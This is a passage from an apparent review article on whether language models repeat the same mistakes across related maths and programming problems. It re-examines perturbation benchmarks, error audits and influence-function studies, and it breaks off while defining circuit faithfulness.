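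The fifth version is a deeper rewrite that keeps the solution plan but changes the setting and the answer. Hao and colleagues also tried the method on a simpler problem from outside the contest, which is to find the smallest positive *n* for which 617*n* and 943*n* leave the same remainder when divided by 18. Subtracting shows that 326*n* must be a multiple of 18. Since 326 is 2 more than a multiple of 18, 2*n* must also be a multiple of 18, so the smallest *n* is 9. The rewrite uses 73*n*, 293*n* and 24, and the same steps give 6.

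Here are the scores of five of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Helpful names | Unrelated names | Misleading names | Meaningless names | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
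| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Changing the names lowered these models' accuracy by at most 5.6 points, while the rewrite lowered the accuracy of the three strongest by 13 to 15. Some of the rewritten problems are harder than the originals, so the larger drop may not all reflect a failure to carry a known plan into a new setting. A model that compared each pair without seeing any results rated 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder than the originals. On the 537 it rated equally hard, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, compared with at most 2.0 for any kind of renaming.

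Hao and colleagues also found that, among problems a typical model had solved in their original form, it failed about 40% of the renamed versions and 70% of the rewrites. When four of the models retried the renamed problems they had failed, with no extra help, they solved about a quarter of them, so some of the failures were due to chance.

These counts leave out the problems that a model failed to begin with, which are the ones that could reveal a repeated mistake. A smaller test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fills part of the gap. Its published totals cover 76 pairs and imply the following split:

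| | Solved the rewrite | Failed the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the original | 19 | 24 |
| Failed the original | 6 | 27 |

The model failed 82% of the rewrites whose originals it had failed, and 56% of those whose originals it had solved. It failed both versions of 27 problems, compared with about 22 expected if the failures were unrelated. So failures tend to persist when the plan stays the same, although a hard original also tends to produce a hard rewrite. Hao and colleagues did not check whether the model made the same error in both versions of those 27 problems. Their analysis of the models' written solutions excludes these problems because it starts from ones solved in their original form.

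### Templates that succeed or fail together

A larger set of repeated failures comes from GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues built by turning school maths problems into templates. Each template fixes the story and the steps of the calculation, and a program fills in new names and numbers. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected 100 templates, translated them so that each exists in 15 languages, and generated 20 problems per template in each language, for a total of 30,000. On average, models scored 3.1 points lower on the new problems than on the original ones.

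For the question of repeated failure, the variation between templates matters more than that drop. Let *q* be a model's chance of solving a random instance of one template, which will be high for some templates and low for others. If σ² is the variance of *q* across templates, and the model tries *n* instances of each, then the variance of its measured scores on the templates is

σ² + E[*q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*.

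The second term comes from which instances happened to be drawn, and it shrinks as *n* grows. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that σ² already makes up 93% of the total when *n* is 20. They concluded that a more precise test would need more templates, since adding instances of the same templates would help little.

That percentage also shows how strongly instances of one template succeed or fail together. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation,

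ρ = σ² / (σ² + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]),

which is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if a model always solves either every instance of a template or none. If we set the total variance to 1, then σ² is 0.93 and E[*q*(1 − *q*)] is 0.07 × 20, or 1.4. So ρ is 0.93/2.33, or about 0.40.

Suppose a model fails 20% of problems overall, and its failures on two instances of the same template have a correlation of 0.40. After it fails one instance, its chance of failing another is 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8, or 52%. After it solves one, the chance is 0.2 × (1 − 0.40), or 12%. Failing one instance therefore makes failing another much more likely, even though the names and numbers are new.

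However, instances of one template share their story and most of their words as well as their arithmetic, so any of these could explain the correlation. The translations help to separate them because they replace every word but keep the story and the arithmetic. In a statistical model of all the results, the part of a template's difficulty that is the same in every language has a standard deviation of 1.21 on the log-odds scale. When Enevoldsen and colleagues also let a template's difficulty vary by language, that variation had a standard deviation of 0.92. Comparing the squares of these numbers suggests that about 60% of the variation between templates is shared across languages, though this figure is rough because the estimates come from slightly different versions of the analysis. Most of what makes a template hard therefore seems to lie in its story or its arithmetic rather than its wording.

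Enevoldsen and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether a model that fails all 20 instances of a template made the same mistake each time or several different ones.

### Looking at the wrong answers

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic and examined some of its wrong answers. Each pair had an original problem and a version with new names and numbers. The model attempted the problems in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing and running a program step by step.

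When the model reasoned in words, it got the original wrong in 21 pairs, and in 16 of those (76%) it also got the new version wrong. When it got the original right, it failed the new version 1.8% of the time. This difference may rest on very few problems, because Kutakh drew about ten versions of each template and ran the original again for each one. Two or three difficult templates could therefore account for all 21 failures.

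One problem asks how many hours someone spends writing to pen pals each week. They write two five-page letters to each of three friends and take six minutes a page, so the answer is three hours. When it wrote step-by-step programs, the model answered six hours in all eight attempts at the original problem. Kutakh suggests that it doubled the time by counting the letters received as well as those sent. With new names and numbers, it failed three times out of eight, so only some of the changes prevented the failure. It never failed this problem when it reasoned in words or wrote a single program.

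On another problem, the model gave much the same wrong answer every time, whichever method it used. Pat has 17 flowers and a flower bed 111 feet long. Each flower grows 12 inches wide, and Pat must leave 1.5 feet between plants. New flowers cost $6 each. The official answer for the cost of filling the bed is $342, but the model kept answering about $162.

The official answer seems to be the wrong one. Dividing 111 by 1.5 gives 74 plants, so Pat needs 57 more, which cost $342, but this leaves no room for the flowers themselves. If each flower takes up one foot and the gap another 1.5, then 111/2.5 gives 44 whole plants, and the 27 that Pat has to buy cost $162. (A 45th plant would just fit, because the last one needs no gap after it.) Kutakh acknowledges that the dataset may be at fault. A template with a faulty answer will produce what looks like a perfectly repeated mistake, so a high correlation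 between instances does not by itself show that a model keeps making an error.

### When a larger input limit rules out the usual method

The opposite experiment keeps a problem looking the same but changes the algorithm it needs. Raising a limit on the input can be enough. Suppose the hiker has 40 items and a bag that holds 10 kilograms, with all weights in whole grams. The standard knapsack program goes through 10,000 capacities for each item, or about 400,000 steps in total, which a computer can do almost instantly.

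Now suppose the weights are in micrograms. The story and the number of items are the same, but the limit is 10 billion, so the same program needs 400 billion steps, which takes more than an hour at 100 million steps a second. A different method splits the items into two groups of 20, each with about a million possible selections, and sorts the first group's selections by weight. For each selection from the second group, it looks up the best selection from the first that still fits. This takes tens of millions of steps, or about a second.

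A contest website might label both problems "knapsack", but the old program solves only one of them. If a model recognises the story and writes the old program for the new problem, it makes a wrong-method error.

Song, Cai and Zhao built *AlgoBench* from changes of this kind. They took 300 contest problems with known solutions and had a model draft new versions. Some versions have larger inputs, some let the data change while the program runs, and others require a different quantity or add a rule that makes a greedy method fail. They kept a new version only if the old reference solution failed on it and a new one passed, and they rejected versions that were too close to mere rewordings. This left 598 problems.

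The study's trap rate is the share of a model's wrong programs that reuse the original problem's algorithm. To find these programs, the researchers look for the old algorithm's structure in the code, check whether the required algorithm is missing, and run tests designed to make the old algorithm fail. The study therefore compares methods problem by problem, but it compares each program with the known solution to the original problem rather than with the same model's attempt at it.

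Song, Cai and Zhao also measure constraint sensitivity (ConSens), the drop in pass@1 between the smallest and largest input limits for versions of the same problem. They raised the limit in six steps from 2,000 to 200,000, and the main drop came between 10,000 and 50,000. Over that range, a quadratic-time algorithm goes from 100 million operations to 2.5 billion.

The trap rate also rose with the limit, but this would happen even if the models wrote the same programs every time. A program that uses the old algorithm passes at a small limit, so it can't count as a failure there. The rise alone therefore doesn't support Song, Cai and Zhao's interpretation that harder limits push models back towards the old algorithm.

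### How often the old algorithm comes back

When the models had only the problem statement to work from, they scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | pass@1, originals | pass@1, new versions | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 44.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 50.0 | 19.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 45.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
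| GPT-5.4 | 92.3 | 55.8 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 12.8 |

Every model does worse on the new versions, and most sometimes fall back on the old algorithm. The exact figures are much less certain. Song, Cai and Zhao fully verified the five older models on only 11 problems, and tested the two newer ones on 52. GPT-4o scores 50.0% on the new versions in this table, but 72.7% on both the originals and the new versions in a separate comparison of the older models. Its trap rate is 19.7% in the table, averages 40.0% in a breakdown by type of change, and is 42.3% in a hand audit of its failures.

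The trap rates may also be shares of all programs rather than only the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved seven of the 11 verified problems on every attempt and never solved the other four. It made five attempts at each problem, so it wrote 20 wrong programs, and a trap rate among those would be a multiple of 5%. The reported 3.6% matches two of all 55 programs. If Song, Cai and Zhao calculated it that way, the share among Gemini's wrong programs is 10%, and the other models' rates may be too low as well.

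Another experiment comes closer to showing that familiarity causes the error. Song, Cai and Zhao searched their collection for the most similar original problem and showed it to the model with the new version. The trap rate rose from 3.6% to 30.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19.2% to 27.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 12.8% to 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. It fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Seeing a similar original problem therefore misleads some models and helps others notice the difference.

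One of the new versions is a knapsack problem in which taking items in order of value per unit of weight no longer works. The models' programs used this greedy method anyway and passed all the ordinary tests, and only the check on the algorithm detected the error. A correctness matrix would record these programs as successes, so weak tests can hide a wrong method that many models share.

### Both experiments on the same problems

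*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests rewordings and changes of algorithm on the same 279 contest maths problems, which makes their effects easier to compare than when they come from different sets of problems. Twelve doctoral students made two separate small edits to each problem, one that left the original method working and one that made it fail. Both edits change the answer.

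o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the versions that keep the method and 78.5% of those that need a new one. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. So a small edit does far more damage when it changes the method than when it does not. But the students also had instructions to make the problems with a new method harder, so the extra failures need not come from misplaced familiarity.

Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 errors on problems where a model failed the version that needs a new method but had solved one of the easier versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to the model using the old problem's method without checking that it still applied, or assuming that the old problem's conditions still held. With so few cases, the true figure for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

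In one of these problems, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random to give talks. The original task is to find the chance that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the new version, the order of the talks is also fixed, and the task is to find the chance that the first speaker sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Huang and colleagues gave the new version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times, and it failed half the time. In 30% of the failures, it treated the new problem as the original one.

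For most models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. Applying the original method to the changed problem usually gives a different number, so a search for repeated answers would miss most cases in which a model reused the method.

When a test changes the rules of arithmetic, a model that still applies the ordinary rules gives a predictable answer, which is usually wrong. *MatheMagic* (2025) counts that wrong answer as a "reversion error" and any other wrong number as a "novel error". In about a fifth of its questions, the old and new rules give the same result. With no examples from which to infer the new rule, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% on the full set and 0.0% once those questions were removed, so all of its correct answers came from ordinary arithmetic.

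*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 famous logic puzzles to make 149 new ones. Models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often because they recalled a solution that no longer applied.

Two other studies address difficulty more directly. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes one piece of logic in a programming task and keeps the description similar. Programmers who had not seen the models' results judged most of the new tasks about as hard as the old ones, including 91% of those in one collection. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) makes famous puzzles easier, then moves the easier versions to new settings with the same logic and answers. If a model solves a puzzle in the new setting but fails the version that resembles the famous one, the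 resemblance is a likely cause. However, a puzzle in a new setting was included only if the model that wrote the setting, either o1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, also solved it. This makes the new settings look easier for those two models than they are.

### False matches between lookalikes

The clearest errors in these experiments occur when a problem looks familiar and the model uses a method that no longer works. Failures also persist across different versions of the same template or plan, as we would expect if errors depended on the required algorithm. But they could persist because of a shared story, a difficult calculation or a faulty official answer, and no one has checked whether the mistake is the same in more than a handful of cases.

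If a model uses the old algorithm on both an original problem and its altered version, the two programs will look alike even though the problems need different algorithms. This makes it harder to infer that problems are similar from similar errors. GPT-5.4 failed 44.2% of the new versions in *AlgoBench*. If it reused the old algorithm in 19.2% of those failures, about 8% of all its programs would falsely match the original problem. If 19.2% is instead a share of all its programs, the figure is 19%.

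False matches are probably rarer between ordinary contest problems, because nobody has edited one to resemble the other. The lookalikes in AlgoSimBench are separate problems that happen to have similar wording, and comparing attempts still helped most models avoid them.

The risk depends on how alike the two stories are. A shared story could explain why a model packs both the hiker's whole items and the flour, oil and rice greedily, but it can't explain why a model fills both the bag and the advert break greedily, because those stories differ. A shared error is therefore better evidence of a shared algorithm when the two problems look different, provided the model doesn't make the same error on everything.

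## Studies that read and classify the errors

To find out whether a model repeats a mistake, someone has to read its failed attempts. Several teams have read many failed attempts and sorted the errors into categories. These categories explain why a model failed, which a score can't show. But most of them apply to every kind of problem or reflect the wording of the problem statement, so they reveal little about which problems share an algorithm.

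### How an audit works

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, gave DeepSeek-R1 80 problems from regional programming contests held in 2024. It solved only five. They then audited the 75 failed programs:

1. Two top members of a university programming team read 60 of the programs at least twice and described each error in a short phrase.
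2. If a program seemed to have several faults, they corrected it until the judge accepted it. They then put the suspected faults back one at a time to confirm which ones caused the failure.
3. They grouped the phrases into categories, and a third person settled disagreements.
4. The same two people labelled the remaining 15 programs separately to see how often they agreed. They set aside errors that fitted no category and added new categories where necessary.

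They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86, which two people would get, for example, if they agreed on 90% of labels when chance alone would give 30%. Fifteen programs is a small sample. Wei and colleagues also seem to have added the categories for specific algorithms after this check, so the 0.86 may not apply to those categories.

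An audit can distinguish a repeated mistake from two unrelated ones, which look identical in a correctness matrix. A single zero in the matrix can also represent several mistakes. Wei and colleagues report percentages consistent with a total of about 160 labels, or roughly two per failed program, so two programs may share one fault and differ in another.

Solvers with equal scores can also have different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation logic.

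### Error types and algorithm types

In the audit of DeepSeek-R1, 63.3% of the labels were for general errors, which can occur in any program. The largest group was flaws in the overall design (28.6%), including a wrong algorithm (12.4%) and a misunderstanding of the task (10.6%). In one misunderstanding, the task was to arrange the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 under a certain condition, using each once, but the program printed 1 and 2 alternately. Another 15.5% were mistakes at the limits of the input, such as a loop that stops one step early.

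The other 36.7% of the labels were for errors specific to one type of algorithm, although the six shares listed for these errors add up to only 29.7%. The shares range from 8.1% for mathematical problems to 3.7% for search. Dynamic programming, recursion and graph problems each have 4.3%, or about seven labels.

These specific errors are tied to algorithm types by definition. For example, only a program that explores a network can forget to mark the places it has visited. Whether the general errors are also related to algorithm type is an open question, because Wei and colleagues do not break them down by type of problem.

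Jha and Jha break down failures by problem type, but they classify them only by the judge's verdict. "Wrong answer" was by far the most common verdict for GPT-4o's failures in all seven problem types, from greedy methods to graphs. Some verdicts depend on how the test is set up. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a plan and a proof before its code, its compile errors rose from 9 to 31, in some cases because the long proof left too little room for the program.

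Zheng and colleagues found one verdict that is linked to a type of problem. Programs written by o3-mini often exceeded the "idleness limit", meaning they stopped responding, and this happened mainly on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge. Interactive problems share a format, but they may need quite different algorithms.

### Twelve puzzles and four kinds of misreading

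The largest audit of this kind is in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 puzzles such as planning a shopping trip or arranging kidney exchanges. In the audited setting, the model only writes the puzzle's rules as code. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of rules, then finds the answer. A wrong answer therefore almost always means that the model described the puzzle wrongly.

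Each program ran on many instances, which are versions of the puzzle with different numbers. On 837 instances across the three models, the solver returned an answer that broke the puzzle's real rules. Twelve puzzles account for 750 of these wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues traced all 750 to four mechanisms.

In the first, the model follows a familiar template instead of the problem statement. In the travelling purchaser puzzle, a buyer must collect a list of goods at the lowest cost and may skip some markets. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required the buyer to visit every market, as in the travelling salesman problem.

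More often, the model drops a rule from a long problem statement. If it includes only seven of nine rules, the solver finds a correct answer to the seven-rule puzzle, and no error message appears. This would happen in the hiker's problem if the statement added that the stove is useless without its fuel can and the program ignored that rule.

Almost as often, the problem statement leaves the output format unclear. In the kidney exchange puzzle, all three models marked anyone without an exchange as their own partner, which the checking program rejects. In the remaining mechanism, a model misreads a marker in the data. GPT-5.3-Codex took a fuel cost of 0 between two places to mean there was no road, when it meant the trip was free.

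| Mechanism | Wrong instances | Share of instances | Faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar template | 120 | 16% | 2.5 |
| Dropped rule | 282 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Unclear output format | 270 | 36% | 9 |
| Misread marker | 78 | 10% | 3 |

The last column is a count from the results for each puzzle. It matters because one program handles every instance of a puzzle, so a single mistake can count dozens of times. The 750 wrong instances come from just 24 programs. The halves arise because Wang and colleagues split the travelling purchaser equally between a familiar template and a dropped rule. The shares are similar either way, so they don't depend on a few puzzles with many instances. (The instances listed puzzle by puzzle add up to 736, but the missing 14 would change little.)

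The labels are less reliable. Wang and colleagues gave each of the other puzzles a single main mechanism, and they report no check of agreement between labellers. Their example of a familiar template, a tour through every market, also fits poorly. Such a tour should cost too much but still obey the rules, and their definitions put answers like that in a separate group outside the audit. The dropped rule is therefore a likelier cause of the rule-breaking answers. If it caused all of them, the share for familiar templates would fall from 16% to about 6%.

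Misreadings probably make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary contest programming, where the model also has to find the algorithm. Hadhoud and colleagues had a model grade written explanations and found that most contained no crucial misreading of the problem, though such misreadings were more common for open-weight models.

### When all three models fail the same puzzle

Wang and colleagues argue that all three models fail on the same puzzles, and that this is strong evidence that the problem lies in the puzzle statements rather than in any one model. They name four such puzzles and write that each contributes at least 100 wrong instances, but by their own counts two of the four contribute only 75 and 44. All three models gave rule-breaking answers on five of the twelve audited puzzles, two models on two, and only one model on the other five.

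Five shared failures are still far more than chance would produce. Apart from the twelve, 13 puzzles had a few rule-breaking answers each. Even if every model had failed all 13, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have failed 23 of the 100 puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex 19 and Gemini 21. If these failures were unrelated, the expected number of puzzles that all three models fail would be 100 × 0.23 × 0.19 × 0.21, or about 0.9.

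So something about these puzzles causes failures, but it isn't necessarily the statement. The models may have learned the same template from similar training data, or the puzzles may have rules that are hard to express as code. The kidney exchange puzzle best supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, because all three models chose the same reasonable format and the statement did not rule it out.

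The coin grid puzzle is weaker evidence of a shared mistake. Each model got exactly 25 instances wrong, but different faults could produce the same count, because a faulty program might fail every instance it answers. The puzzle's label is "dropped rule", but Wang and colleagues do not report whether all three models dropped the same rule. A direct test would be to clarify the problem statements and see whether the failures stop.

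If the problem statements cause these errors, the errors would be poor evidence of which problems are related. For example, the label for an unclear output format covers kidney exchange, packing squares into a larger square, and drawing lines between pairs of points on a grid, which have little in common as algorithms.

The models also attempted the puzzles in plain Python, writing the search themselves, and many of the same failures recurred. On a puzzle about scheduling a rehearsal, the three models got 14, 14 and 44 instances wrong in both settings. A model can therefore repeat a misreading when it writes a different kind of program, but here it was solving the same puzzle from the same statement.

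### Describing a mistake by its repair

A label such as "dropped rule" covers many different mistakes. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake more exactly, by the edit that turns the wrong answer into the right one. In its exercises, students translate sentences into logical formulas.

In one exercise, Bob goes to the cinema only if Celine does. The correct formula is *B* → *C* (if Bob goes, Celine goes), but students often write *C* → *B*. In another, a user interface fails only if the database or the back end fails. The correct formula is *F* → *G*, where *F* means that the interface fails and *G* means that the database or the back end fails, but students often write *G* → *F*. Swapping the two sides of the arrow corrects both answers, so the mistakes match even though the exercises have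 different subjects and formulas.

A repair has two patterns, here *Y*₁ → *Y*₂ and *Y*₂ → *Y*₁, in which each *Y* can stand for any formula. It explains a mistake if the first pattern occurs somewhere in the wrong formula and replacing it with the second gives exactly the correct formula. A language model reads about 50 mistakes at a time and proposes repairs. An ordinary program then counts how many mistakes each repair explains and discards the repairs that explain too few.

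The repairs explained 84% of 6,106 wrong answers to 58 sentences, compared with 72% for a list that researchers had earlier compiled by hand. In a logic for statements about time, the repairs explained only 36%. For 16 of the 38 most common groups in a logic of necessity and possibility, a teacher judged the main repair too general to identify a specific mistake.

To apply this to a model's programs, researchers would need a corrected version of each failed program. A reference solution would be unsuitable because it may be written in a completely different way, and the edit would then reflect style more than the mistake. Wei and colleagues made suitable pairs when they corrected programs by hand. Software can already turn programs into the tree structures that the method compares, and the judge's tests could confirm each repair. Killich and colleagues had about 105 wrong answers per sentence,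 so a model would also have to attempt each problem many times to produce enough failures.

The method would work for many implementation errors but miss most wrong-method errors, which are the ones that Li and Mooney's argument for comparing two attempts relies on. If a knapsack program runs its loop in the wrong direction, the repair is to reverse the loop, and this is the same for the bag problem and the adverts problem. A program that packs greedily has no such simple, shared repair, because switching to dynamic programming means rewriting nearly the whole program.

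### Mistakes written on request

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to imitate students. For each of 37 beginner exercises, a model had to write several Java programs, each with one believable mistake. They measured variety by tree edit distance, which counts the pieces of a program's grammatical structure that must change to turn it into another.

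Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same error every time on an exercise named "sortasum", where the average distance between its errors was 8. On "fix45" the average was 211. The exercises fall into three groups by how many attempts students submitted, a rough sign of difficulty. Gemini's average distance was 62 in the easiest group, 83 in the middle group and 75 in the hardest. Its errors were more varied in the two harder groups than in the easiest, but Keramati and colleagues did not adjust for program length, and longer programs leave room for larger distances.

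The models made these errors on request, so the results show which mistakes they can imitate but not which ones they make when trying to write a correct program. The distances also compare only programs written for the same exercise. Nobody checked whether the repeated error on "sortasum" would also appear on a similar exercise.

### Broad and narrow categories

Two researchers also sorted 196 of the requested errors, all by Claude Sonnet 4, into eight categories. The errors came from 37 different exercises, yet 46% were faulty conditions and 22% were boundary mistakes. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that missed edge cases were a prominent failure of every model they tested. Nearly every problem has edge cases, such as a bag too small for any item or a route that starts where it ends. Two programs that both miss an edge case, or are both too slow, could therefore have been written for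 almost any two problems.

Even an unusual mistake may have no link to the algorithm. When Wang and colleagues had models write their own search in Python, some programs stopped after a fixed number of steps and returned a filler answer. On the square-packing puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex put every square in the same corner. In a chess puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed squares row by row and added the comment "hope for the best". DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same mistake in its programs for pairing roommates and for filling in a number crossword, though these problems share little beyond the need for a long search.

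Narrower categories could be more informative, but they soon have too few examples. Wei and colleagues divide dynamic programming errors into four kinds, but the four kinds have only about seven labels in total, which leaves hardly any pairs to compare. Killich and colleagues had far more data and met the same problem. The repair that replaces "or" with "and" explains 128 mistakes when it can apply anywhere in a formula, but only 17 when it is restricted to formulas of the form "if A or B, then not C".

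Narrow labels also depend more on the labeller. Under Wei and colleagues' definitions, greedy packing of the hiker's bag could count as a wrong algorithm, a bad local choice in a greedy method, or a greedy method without proof. The last two labels would wrongly group the bag problem with greedy problems. One of the paper's examples is a program that seems to treat a triangular board as square. The error is described as an incomplete search in the text but has the code for a recursion error in the caption, and it could equally be a misunderstanding of the task.

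A labeller who knows the right algorithm can create the match between two errors. If the label is "greedy where 0/1 knapsack is needed", the bag and advert problems will share it only because the labeller has already recognised both as knapsack problems. To avoid this, labellers could work without the solutions, find a counterexample to show that a greedy program fails, and record only the method it used. But the label would then be "greedy method that fails", which is again a broad category.

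## Evidence from inside the models and their training data

Failed attempts can show which errors a model made, but not why it would repeat them on a similar problem. There are three plausible reasons: the model may have learned to handle both problems from the same training documents, it may process both with the same internal components, or it may use a few habitual methods on almost everything. The first two would make errors recur mainly on similar problems, while habitual methods would make them recur on unrelated problems too. There is some evidence for all three, but most of it comes from correct answers or small models, so it makes repeated errors plausible without showing that they happen.

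### How influence functions work

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text of the training documents becomes more likely. The direct way to measure how one document affected an answer is to retrain the model without that document and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take millions of training runs.

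An influence function estimates the change from the finished model instead. Let *a* be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the probability of the answer fastest, and let *d* be the same for the text of the document. The document's influence on the answer is roughly

*a*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*,

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. The score is positive if learning the document made the answer more likely, and negative if it made the answer less likely. For a model with billions of parameters *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

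Researchers could also apply this method to wrong answers. If a model uses a greedy algorithm to pack both the hiker's bag and the advert break, they could score every training document for its influence on each wrong program. Similar scores would suggest that both errors came from the same material. But the best-known study of this kind used maths questions that the models mostly get right.

### Questions that draw on the same documents

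In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored a sample of 5 million training documents against 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions for each model. The maths tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations. Each model had to get at least 80% of a task's questions right for the task to be included.

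The researchers then measured how strongly the 5 million scores for one question correlated with those for another. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions, and pairs from different maths tasks mostly showed no correlation. So documents tended to have similar effects on answers that needed the same procedure. The link is modest, though, because a correlation of 0.32 means that one question's scores account for only about 10% of the variation in the other's.

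Surface similarity could produce the same result, since the slope questions differ only in their numbers. Ruis and colleagues therefore added control questions that look similar but need no reasoning, such as one that gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. For the smaller model, these had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. The researchers also counted the pairs within each maths task whose correlation was higher than any between that task and a question that needs no reasoning:

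| Model and task | Pairs above that level, out of 190 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 | 44% |
| 7B, slopes | 120 | 63% |
| 35B, slopes | 138 | 73% |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 | 18% |

They concluded that superficial similarity mainly explains the correlations for linear equations. Layout also matters for slopes. Two of the larger model's answers with identical steps and layout had a correlation of 0.89, while two of the smaller model's answers that reached the same result with different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

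The study supports the idea that models draw on shared training material when answering near-identical questions, such as two slope questions. It did not test problems with the same procedure but different stories, such as the bag and the advert break, which look far less alike.

### Checking influence by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. Ruis and colleagues did read many of the top documents. They found instructions for calculating a slope, in code or mathematics, among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's. But for one slope question, the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse.

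Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test on small models. They removed the training sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model without them, and kept the test items that only the full model got right. An influence function should give the removed sentences high scores for these items. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a plain BM25 word search found the reflexive sentences perfectly. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were only indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". High-scoring sentences therefore tend to be useful, but the useful part may not be the procedure that a researcher has in mind.

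Deleting whole types of training material gives more direct evidence. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models on web text and on arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short programs. The training problems included ones that multiply and then add, and the test problems reversed the order. The researchers took a model that had just begun to solve the test problems, with 17 right out of 200, and continued its training without one of the formats:

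| Material removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Short programs | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so removing them took away practice in both the format and the arithmetic. Descriptions and programs for the same kind of calculation stayed in the training data, but the model could not use them on the test without the worked examples. A model this small may learn a procedure in one format and still be largely unable to use it in another. If so, shared training material would not make errors carry over between problems that look different. Earlier work that Ruis and colleagues cite found that larger models rely on more abstractly related documents, so larger models may be better at using a procedure across formats.

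Ruis and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.02 on average) between their two models' scores for the same questions. The models may still have learned from the same kinds of material. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text and changed only the random seed or a training setting, the rankings of individual blocks correlated at most 0.09 between runs, but the differences between formats recurred.

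Some training material also affects several kinds of task. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning, the training that follows the main stage, and found that difficult programming examples strongly influenced maths reasoning. A faulty method learned from such examples could therefore cause mistakes on problems that don't share an algorithm.

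### Circuits for different versions of a task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether the model still behaves as before. Let *m* be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is then

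(*m* with the circuit only − *m* with everything disabled) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with everything disabled).

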